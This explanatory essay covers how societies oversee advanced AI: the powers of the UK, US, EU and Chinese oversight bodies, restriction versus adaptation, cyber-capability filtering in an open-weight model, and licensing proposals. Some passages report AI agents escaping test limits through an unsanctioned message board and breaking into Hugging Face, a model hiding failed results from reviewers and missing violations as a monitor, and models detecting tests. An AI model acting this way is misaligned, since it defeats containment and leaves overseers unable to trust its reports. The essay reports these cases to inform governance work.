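# What a Society Needs in Order to Oversee Advanced AI

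## What does it mean for a society to oversee advanced AI?

Overseeing advanced AI means finding out what AI systems and their developers do, judging it, and being able to have it changed. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and the agents built on them, which are programs that plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model in this class is called a frontier model. Governments do part of the overseeing, as do private auditors and researchers. Hospitals, banks and election offices have to deal with the problems they miss.

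A handful of companies build frontier models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with Moonshot AI and DeepSeek among their Chinese rivals. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted at least 700 million people using leading systems every week, and judged that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Ten months later, the half-hour figure is well out of date. By October, strong coding agents were solving about two thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic work at a computer's command line. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives scores of 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 65.7% for Moonshot's own model and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

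Suppose a new model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital computers. Somebody has to notice this, ideally by testing the model before its release. Somebody has to judge whether a high score in a laboratory means that real hospitals are in danger. Somebody also needs the power to intervene, for instance by making the developer fix the model or hold it back. If the model gets out anyway, hospitals have to absorb the attacks, with updated software, backups and a practised way of working on paper for a week. Noticing, judging and intervening are oversight in the strict sense. Absorbing belongs with them because no overseer catches everything, and the less harm a society can absorb, the fewer mistakes its overseers can make. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that models now often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability.

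### Authority and capacity

Suppose a regulator has the legal power to inspect a developer's safety tests, and the developer hands over several thousand pages of results. Nobody on the regulator's staff can tell whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The regulator has authority but lacks capacity, meaning the people, powers, tools, money and routines that let an institution do a task, as distinct from the legal duty to do it.

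When drivers reported that their Toyotas accelerated unintentionally, the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate the control systems. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) took this as a sign of how poorly equipped governments were for AI. The US government had little AI expertise, and it was scattered across many agencies. Brundage and Bryson thought the scattering was partly healthy, because many agencies deal with AI in their own work. The shortage was harder to fix, because industry paid far more. They proposed a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, a broader version of an idea from the legal scholar Ryan Calo. They also proposed hiring rules like those of ARPA-E, an energy research agency that the law allows to recruit quickly and at competitive salaries.

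Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told the BBC that it was much too early to think about regulating AI. Brundage and Bryson replied that governments already had an AI policy, which included research grants, rules for driverless cars and patent law, and that they might as well make it knowledgeably.

By 2021 the debate had turned to what kind of institution to build. The European Parliament had twice called for a European AI Agency with its own technical, legal and ethical expertise. In April of that year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which relied on a network of bodies to test, certify and inspect AI systems but created no single agency. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, used such an agency as a test case. Its designers would have to decide its purpose, its geography (who belongs to it and how far its jurisdiction reaches) and its capacity (both staff and infrastructure).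 Stix also warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices constrain later ones. This counts against building one in haste, since a body designed around the AI of 2021 would have had to deal with ChatGPT the following year.

Skilled staff can do little without access to the models. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was responsible for testing frontier models but was not getting them before release. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that companies were therefore releasing frontier models that no public body had checked first.

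### Restricting AI and adapting to it

Bernardi and colleagues also trace how AI leads to harm, to show where a society can act. Someone develops a capability, and it diffuses as various users get access to it. Someone then uses it in a way that could do harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. The use is sending AI-written messages to the staff of, say, an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact might be that a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon.

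Measures early in the chain change the AI or restrict who gets it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or keep it on the company's own servers and filter its inputs and outputs. Societal adaptation takes AI capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm they cause. Climate policy is divided in the same way, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

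Adaptation can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A company avoids some phishing by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find. The state helps by making punishment credible enough to deter criminals. This counts as avoidance because punishment, though it follows a crime, mainly affects people deciding whether to commit one. To defend against the messages that still arrive, the company trains its staff, flags suspicious mail and requires a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy for theft, it might plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that the buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

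Bernardi and colleagues offer no formula, but their definitions come close to one. If *N* is the number of harmful attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* the average loss from a success, then

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L*

Avoidance lowers *N*, defence lowers *p* and remedy lowers *L*. Halving all three cuts the loss to an eighth, so several modest measures can reduce it more than one large one. But changing one factor can also change another. A criminal whose messages fail more often may send more of them, and with AI the extra messages cost almost nothing.

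The case for moving effort towards adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of training AI models. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Smaller and smaller actors reach whatever level of ability a government decides to control, until control would mean supervising individual citizens. Restriction also blocks good uses, because a model without knowledge of virology is less helpful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

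Supporters of restriction can answer that the newest abilities still appear first in a few companies, so a rule that binds those companies gives everyone else more time. Bernardi and colleagues accept this and recommend staged release for that reason. They present adaptation as a complement to restriction.

### An election, stage by stage

One of the paper's examples is election manipulation, where development and diffusion have already happened. Almost anyone can use good generators of text, images and voices, and people can run some of them on their own machines. A developer can still make its model refuse to imitate a candidate, or mark its output as AI-made, but a determined manipulator will pick a different model.

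The harmful use is making and spreading synthetic content, such as a recording in which a candidate seems to say something disgraceful, perhaps in versions tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters come to hold false beliefs relevant to their vote. They may think the recording is genuine, or go to the wrong polling station after receiving a false message. The impact is an election result that differs from what the electorate wanted, and a loss of trust that can lead to instability. Once people know that fakes can be convincing, a politician can also dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

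A state can help prevent AI-enabled election interference by making it a crime, within the limits of free speech, and platforms can require proof that a human being is behind each new account, which makes networks of bots harder to run. Defences for voters and the channels that reach them include awareness campaigns, records of where a photograph came from and how it was edited, detection software, and corrective notes under misleading posts. The remedies are impartial investigation and, in an extreme case, a new election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes.

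Bernardi and colleagues mean this as an illustration and do not vouch for any item in it. Several have clear drawbacks. Proof of humanity may require people to identify themselves to a platform before they can talk about politics. Rerunning an election requires robust evidence of manipulation, without which the rerun itself would look fraudulent. Remedies, the last step in the chain, therefore depend on someone having watched the earlier steps closely enough to prove what happened.

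### Resilience

A fixed list of measures becomes outdated as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle, and resilience as the capacity to keep it going. A society identifies and assesses the risks, develops and compares possible responses, then carries out the chosen ones and measures whether they work, which begins the next round. In the election case, an agency might track what the generators can do and collect reports of fakes. Researchers might run trials of warning labels, and after polling day someone would check whether the labels had helped keep voters from being misled.

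A society may know the answer and still not act on it. Societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were common knowledge, and smoking was a simpler problem because a single product directly caused the harm. Timing is also harder with AI, where officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If officials act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

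Measuring resilience has proved difficult. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) distinguish a country's vulnerability, which is the background conditions that expose it to harm, from its coping capacity, which it uses right after a shock, and its adaptive capacity, which works over years. They applied the framework to Australia using public data and found specific gaps, including in stockpiles for health emergencies. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

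There is also a political objection to resilience. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note that technology companies have adopted the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Talk of resilience can make a technology look inevitable and shift responsibility to the people who must adjust to it. Simons and colleagues respond with a method for assessing what a firm that deploys AI agents contributes to other people's ability to cope, and they try it on Microsoft's public documents. This answers only part of the objection, because even when the seller is assessed, a hospital may still have to pay for better defences against a product it never bought.

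### What restriction achieved with Kimi K3.1 Pro

The objection would be stronger if restriction alone were enough. Moonshot AI came close to testing this in October 2026, when it was about to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, and its maker can then no longer withdraw it or monitor its use. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks for reward, while keeping its general coding skills. The company did not want the weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

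Moonshot could measure the effect of the filtering because it also had a similar version without it. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score rose by 47.7 points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.2 without it, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. It probably removed so little because attacking software and repairing it take much the same understanding, so a model that becomes very good at programming picks up most of what an attacker needs.

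TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the model's weights were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it far too big for a home computer, but an organisation with enough servers can run it.

Moonshot can fairly argue that its release gave attackers little they could not find elsewhere. By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, and the best closed models did better still. Open weights also let organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But the next developer can make the same argument by pointing to Moonshot, and each such release raises the level of hacking skill that is freely available.

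Public bodies were already aware of this. In July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the earlier model before its weights were due to be released, as they report in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers can keep evaluating a model after its weights are published, but nobody can recall the copies, so most of the remaining work falls to those who have to deal with the attacks.

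### Four fields with one problem

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and K3.1 Pro followed fourteen weeks later, on 23 October. Few institutions change anything important in that time. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) uses the term "structural misalignment" for the general condition in which technical capability, the capacity to govern it and its social results develop at different speeds. Herrera argues that when governance arrives late, the important arrangements are already locked in. The argument is conceptual and not based on measurements, but the Kimi dates fit it well enough.

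It is also why expert bodies, privacy, synthetic content and cyber defence should be treated as one subject, though each has its own specialists and laws. An expert body has to judge a new model while still working out how to test the last one. Privacy has always depended partly on how much work it takes to watch people, and AI can do that work long before a parliament rewrites its surveillance law. Courts and voters are used to treating recordings as good evidence, a habit that formed when fakes were hard to make. A hospital that updates its software once a quarter could have installed one update when the best Kimi model solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and the next when the best one solved four fifths.

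## What can today's expert oversight bodies do?

An expert oversight body is a public organisation with technical staff who test or supervise advanced AI. The oldest that test frontier models are the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States each set up in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. About ten other governments have followed. The powers of these oversight bodies differ widely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled engineers but no legal power over the companies whose models they test. The European Union's AI Office can fine those companies billions of euros, but it has no right to test a model before it goes on sale.

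The table compares four expert oversight bodies by their staff, their budget, whether they get models before release, and whether they can demand information, punish a developer or stop a release. The American one is CAISI, which the US administration renamed CAISSI in October 2026.

| Body | Staff and money | Models before release | Demand information | Punish | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
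| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff; £100m start-up money in 2023 | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| CAISSI (US) | $10m in 2024 | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its tasks | No right to them | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A national regulator with provincial offices | Yes, for chatbots and similar services open to the Chinese public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

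### A tester without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government founded in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The institute is a research organisation inside a government department. Its staff receive a model from the developer, try to get it to show dangerous abilities, and report their findings to the developer and ministers. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

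Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, rate the record of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) highly. They credit its tests of models before release with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States use Inspect, the free software AISI wrote for running such tests. AISI has also drawn good engineers into the civil service for less than industry pays. The number of vulnerabilities is decent evidence that government testers find flaws that a company's own testers miss. It is weaker evidence that AISI influences developers, since it does not show how often they held back or changed a model as a result.

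All of this depends on the developers' consent. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and only new legislation could give it that power.

AISI cannot compel a company to explain an accident. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating over an unsanctioned message board, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British House of Commons' science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. OpenAI was free to refuse any request from AISI for its records of the incident.

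### The American order of June 2026

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the added task of defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, not machines cleverer than people. President Trump made it the official name for AI in September 2026, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reported, and NIST changed its vocabulary to match. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new title by 30 September.

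The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It tests for national security risks, mainly in cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second arrangement centred on the intelligence agencies.

Trump had been due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but backed out that day, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews and then dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the May draft and the signed order, which cut the government's time with a model before release from up to 90 days to up to 30.

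The process starts with a classified benchmark. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop secret tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of the White House science office, the director of CISA and officials from the Pentagon. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Next the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer can choose together with the government, and general release comes last. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may also get early access, so that they can look for flaws in their own systems. (The order also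 sets up a clearinghouse for such flaws, which belongs to cyber defence.)

Developers may take part in testing under the executive order, but they don't have to. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that stays out faces no penalty. If the government's testers find something alarming two days before a model's release, the order gives them no means of stopping it.

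It also covers only models with strong cyber abilities, because those are what the benchmark measures. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that because the threshold is secret, the government can cover more or fewer models without telling the public.

Even so, companies face some pressure to join the voluntary arrangement. Levi and colleagues warned that those that declined might find it harder to win government contracts or to qualify as trusted partners. Within six weeks the pressure seemed to go further. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The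 administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases by private companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described a shift of power from the companies to the government.

Both accounts can be true. A company that sells to the federal government, and needs its goodwill on much else, may treat a request as an instruction even though no law requires it to. The informal framework was already in use when the 60 days for designing the formal one ran out on 1 August. The weakness of the informal framework is that outsiders cannot check it. A licensing authority has to publish its criteria and give reasons, and a developer can challenge a refusal in court, whereas a telephone call from the White House gives the developer nothing to appeal.

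### Bills for compulsory review

Some members of Congress want to replace this with a law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI, with reviews that developers could not refuse. Hawley welcomed the June order and said he would go further.

A year later the Senate was drafting a wider framework for AI. In a letter of 16 September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many allies asked for, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits that companies cannot decline, and freedom for the states to pass stricter laws. They accepted that the companies' voluntary disclosures were a step forward, but said they went "only as far as tech companies will allow".

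Congress had not passed such a law by the November elections, in which the Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce theirs unless the outgoing Congress passes it in its last weeks. The bill has a better chance than before, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, though his position may be softening. His AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

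### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026, two days after Trump met British prime minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

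Anthropic seemed to have complied already. It had announced its Mythos 5.1 model only for a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. AISI did not get the model. This was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier".

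On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give models to AISI before release. The 17-day figure is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had begun withholding them before the first report.

There was a case for the American position. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous to share before anyone has repaired the most exposed systems, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own first. An ally that waits three weeks for a test loses little if the release is still months away, but developers often release a model soon after the last test. If the American review takes up the whole final month, the British review starts after the model is public, too late for a warning from AISI to shape the release. A second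 team also finds things the first missed, which is why AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July.

AISI's access turned out to depend on the White House, to which it does not answer, as well as on developers' goodwill. The company that withheld a model had cooperated with AISI for years and gave no sign of having fallen out with it. AISI lost access and later regained it without Britain breaking or passing any law.

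### What the law can compel

The AI Act gives the European Union's AI Office powers that neither AISI nor CAISI has. The Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office is part of the European Commission's technology department, although the European Parliament had asked for a separate agency.

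If the Office suspects that a new model can help attackers shut down a power grid, it can order the developer to hand over documents, including the company's own test results. If the documents don't settle the question, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access through an interface or even the source code. If the risk proves serious, the Office can require the developer to reduce it and, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

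A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can start this process. If its members have reason to suspect a concrete risk at European level, they can send the Office a "qualified alert", and they can ask it to obtain information from a developer for them. The panel cannot fine anyone or order a recall, but it makes outside warnings harder to ignore, because the Office has to deal with an alert that carries the names of experts the Commission selected.

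The Act is limited mainly by when its duties apply and by how willing the Commission is to enforce them. The duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations, or when it becomes clear that it will. The Commission may therefore know about a powerful model before its release, but it has no general right to test the model before then. It is unclear how far the rules cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratories. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so fining an American developer several billion euros would have diplomatic consequences.

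China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can act before an AI service is released. Since August 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. A company that launches without them risks an order to suspend the service. This regulator has the most formal power of the four bodies, but its assessments are a poor way to find out whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. Under the national standard, companies ask a model large sets of questions and check the answers for forbidden political content, discrimination, infringement of rights and similar problems. And because the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, they do not clearly cover model weights that a Chinese company posts on a foreign site, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

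AISI's closest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Several universities, state research institutes and laboratories launched it in February 2025, and it represents China in international discussions of AI safety. It brings together people who can test models but has no authority over the companies that make them.

### Goodwill or law

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the events of September that AISI should not make its future depend on early access that someone else can take away. They want it to help build up Britain's private testing firms and to research problems that neither superpower can investigate as a neutral party, such as how to identify and trace what AI agents do. Other critics go further and call for a statutory right to test.

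Supporters of the present arrangement argue that voluntary cooperation has given governments earlier access to models than law has. AISI has tested American models before release for much of its existence, while the European Office, despite its statutory powers, has to wait for most models to reach the market. Cooperation may also bring better information. A developer whose engineers work with government testers will volunteer information that officials would not have known to request. If those testers could fine the company, its lawyers would want to review the engineers' messages before they were sent.

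The comparison with AISI is fair, but it covers only one law, the EU's AI Act. The EU tied its powers to the sale of a product because it regulates products in general that way. A legislature could create a right of access before release, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, and China already has something similar. AISI's earlier access through goodwill is therefore a reason not to copy the AI Act, but a weaker reason not to legislate at all. The worry about candour is more serious, but governments can address it, for example by keeping testers separate from the people who impose fines, as many countries do when they investigate air accidents.

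A legal right of access differs from voluntary access mainly when a developer has a reason to refuse, either because a competitor is about to launch or because the developer already suspects what the testers will find. Goodwill is least reliable in those cases, and those releases most need a second opinion. In September, however, a government refused access. A British statute would have forced Anthropic to disobey either the British or the US government, and Britain is the smaller market. A right of access would therefore help AISI much more when a company is reluctant than when the US government is.

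### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can still warn people, and it did so more forcefully than before at the end of November, when its directors sent the prime minister a four-page letter about the use of AI to build AI. His office published the letter the next day. AISI's *Technical primer*, released at the same time, explains the mechanism. AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. The loop becomes recursive self-improvement when it no longer needs human intervention. The primer leaves open how far and how fast this will go, and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

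*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gives figures for how much research AI now does at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The directors also told Burnham that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They stressed their uncertainty, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

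AISI had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed other transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. When it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, it missed them in 51%. It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs. The evaluation is also a sign that AISI was working on OpenAI's newest model some weeks after the White House relented.

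The evidence behind the warning is limited. Companies supply the figures for the share of research that AI leads, and there is no standard way to measure it, so the jump from 1% to 26% in six months may partly reflect what Anthropic chose to count. AISI produced the findings on GPT-6.2 Astra itself, but they cover one model in test conditions. Together, the figures and findings support the letter's narrower claim that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, though they don't prove that control will fail. A testing institute is well placed to make that claim because it concerns missing evidence.

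### The Manchester Compact

Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had spoken two days earlier to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, and asked both what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do.

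Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

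AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. It will also offer its expertise to other countries, and help to companies that want an independent evaluation. The latest Budget added £500 million for a package that covers frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it is unclear how much of that will go to AISI.

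The third guardrail would turn AISI's way of working into an international norm. Yet Britain has no law that requires developers to give independent experts access, and it is not about to pass one. In September, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, and Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for such a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

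There is a reasonable case for seeking international agreement before passing a national law. The main developers are American and Chinese, and a British law could reach them only through the British market. Rules shared by several large economies would be much harder to avoid. But international agreement usually takes longer than national legislation, and a country that already has a law can show others a working example. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027. If developers keep releasing models fourteen weeks apart, as Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were, each will release three more by then. Burnham conceded that governments might have to begin before the summit.

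The compact also needs signatures from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if both countries take part. Both are in the G20, but G20 declarations are political commitments that no court enforces. Even with a signed compact, AISI would still have to ask developers for access, though it would have a better argument for getting it.

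### Testers and scientists across borders

The institutes have had their own network since 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. China is not a member. In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise in testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information and cyber security. Such exercises matter because two laboratories can get different scores from what they believe is the same test, and a government cannot act on a foreign result unless it knows how the testers got it.

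Most of the network's member institutes are small. Japan's has had about 23 employees, Singapore's has received about 10 million Singapore dollars a year, and Australia's, founded in November 2025, has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years. The network lets them use methods that they could not develop alone. It has no power over developers, and it cannot make members share results from confidential access. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name suits the members' joint work, which is developing measurement methods, while each government decides for itself how to act on the measurements.

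In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider reach than the national institutes but does less. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a summary every year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel may not deal with military uses. It does not test models, and it cannot ask a developer for documents or delay a release. It knows only what the companies and the national institutes choose to publish about unreleased systems.

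The panel is most valuable to the many countries that have no institute. A health ministry in a poor country cannot evaluate a frontier model, and without the panel it would have to rely on what the seller or a foreign government said about it. A summary by scientists from every region is a better starting point, though a yearly report is slow for a field where models change every few months. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the companies whose models the panel has to assess, voted against.

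## Should the state, private auditors or the industry do the overseeing?

Britain's AI Security Institute is good at testing models, but this has not given it any power over the companies that make them. Several proposals would give whoever tests the models power over the companies too, but they differ on who that should be. A hypothetical case helps to compare them.

A week before a company plans to release a frontier model, testers try to get it to help them break into a hospital's network. They succeed six times in a hundred attempts, and the standard allows one. The company objects that the testers had switched off the filters that will protect the public version. A rival is about to launch too, so a delay would be expensive.

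### A public licensing agency

In the simplest design, the company needs a government licence before it can release the model, as a drug maker does for a new medicine. The agency's staff see the six successes and withhold the licence. They might agree to repeat the test with the filters on. If the model still fails, the company can't launch on Monday, whatever its rival does. The company can go to court, but fixing the model will usually be quicker.

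A licence is useful only if the agency's rules fit the technology. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. For example, many rules apply only to models above a certain size or training cost. Lawmakers chose those thresholds before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and many of the thresholds would not have covered them.

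The agency also has to be quick enough to test every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one developer's policy blueprint, thought this was possible because there are only about five frontier developers. It thought having the government assess models could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, and more independent.

Political independence is harder to secure. After the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISSI, the American testing institute, were informally answering to a White House office. A licensing agency in that position might approve a model to stay ahead of China, or refuse it because its maker had annoyed the president.

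### A self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation is a body run by an industry that sets and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a public supervisor. The example in most proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a detailed version for AI. Every company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. They could not put a model into use, even internally, until it had passed a set of safety tests.

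In the imagined case, the organisation's examiners would first try to settle with the company, perhaps by agreeing on a short delay, further tests and closer monitoring after launch. A company that disputed the result could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the public supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor would decide on large fines and on whether to suspend a model already on sale.

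Thomas expects an industry to write rules faster and more expertly than officials can, but the industry's best strategy may be to write one undemanding set of rules and stop. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's response was inadequate.

The design also relies on competitors wanting each other policed. The rival in the imagined case would welcome a delay to Monday's launch. But it knows that its own model could fail next month, and half a dozen companies can easily settle on a standard that is comfortable for them all.

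The main protection against this is the board. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of independents. Each new independent member would need the support of both groups. This should produce members the companies respect, but it would also let the companies veto the people who are supposed to restrain them.

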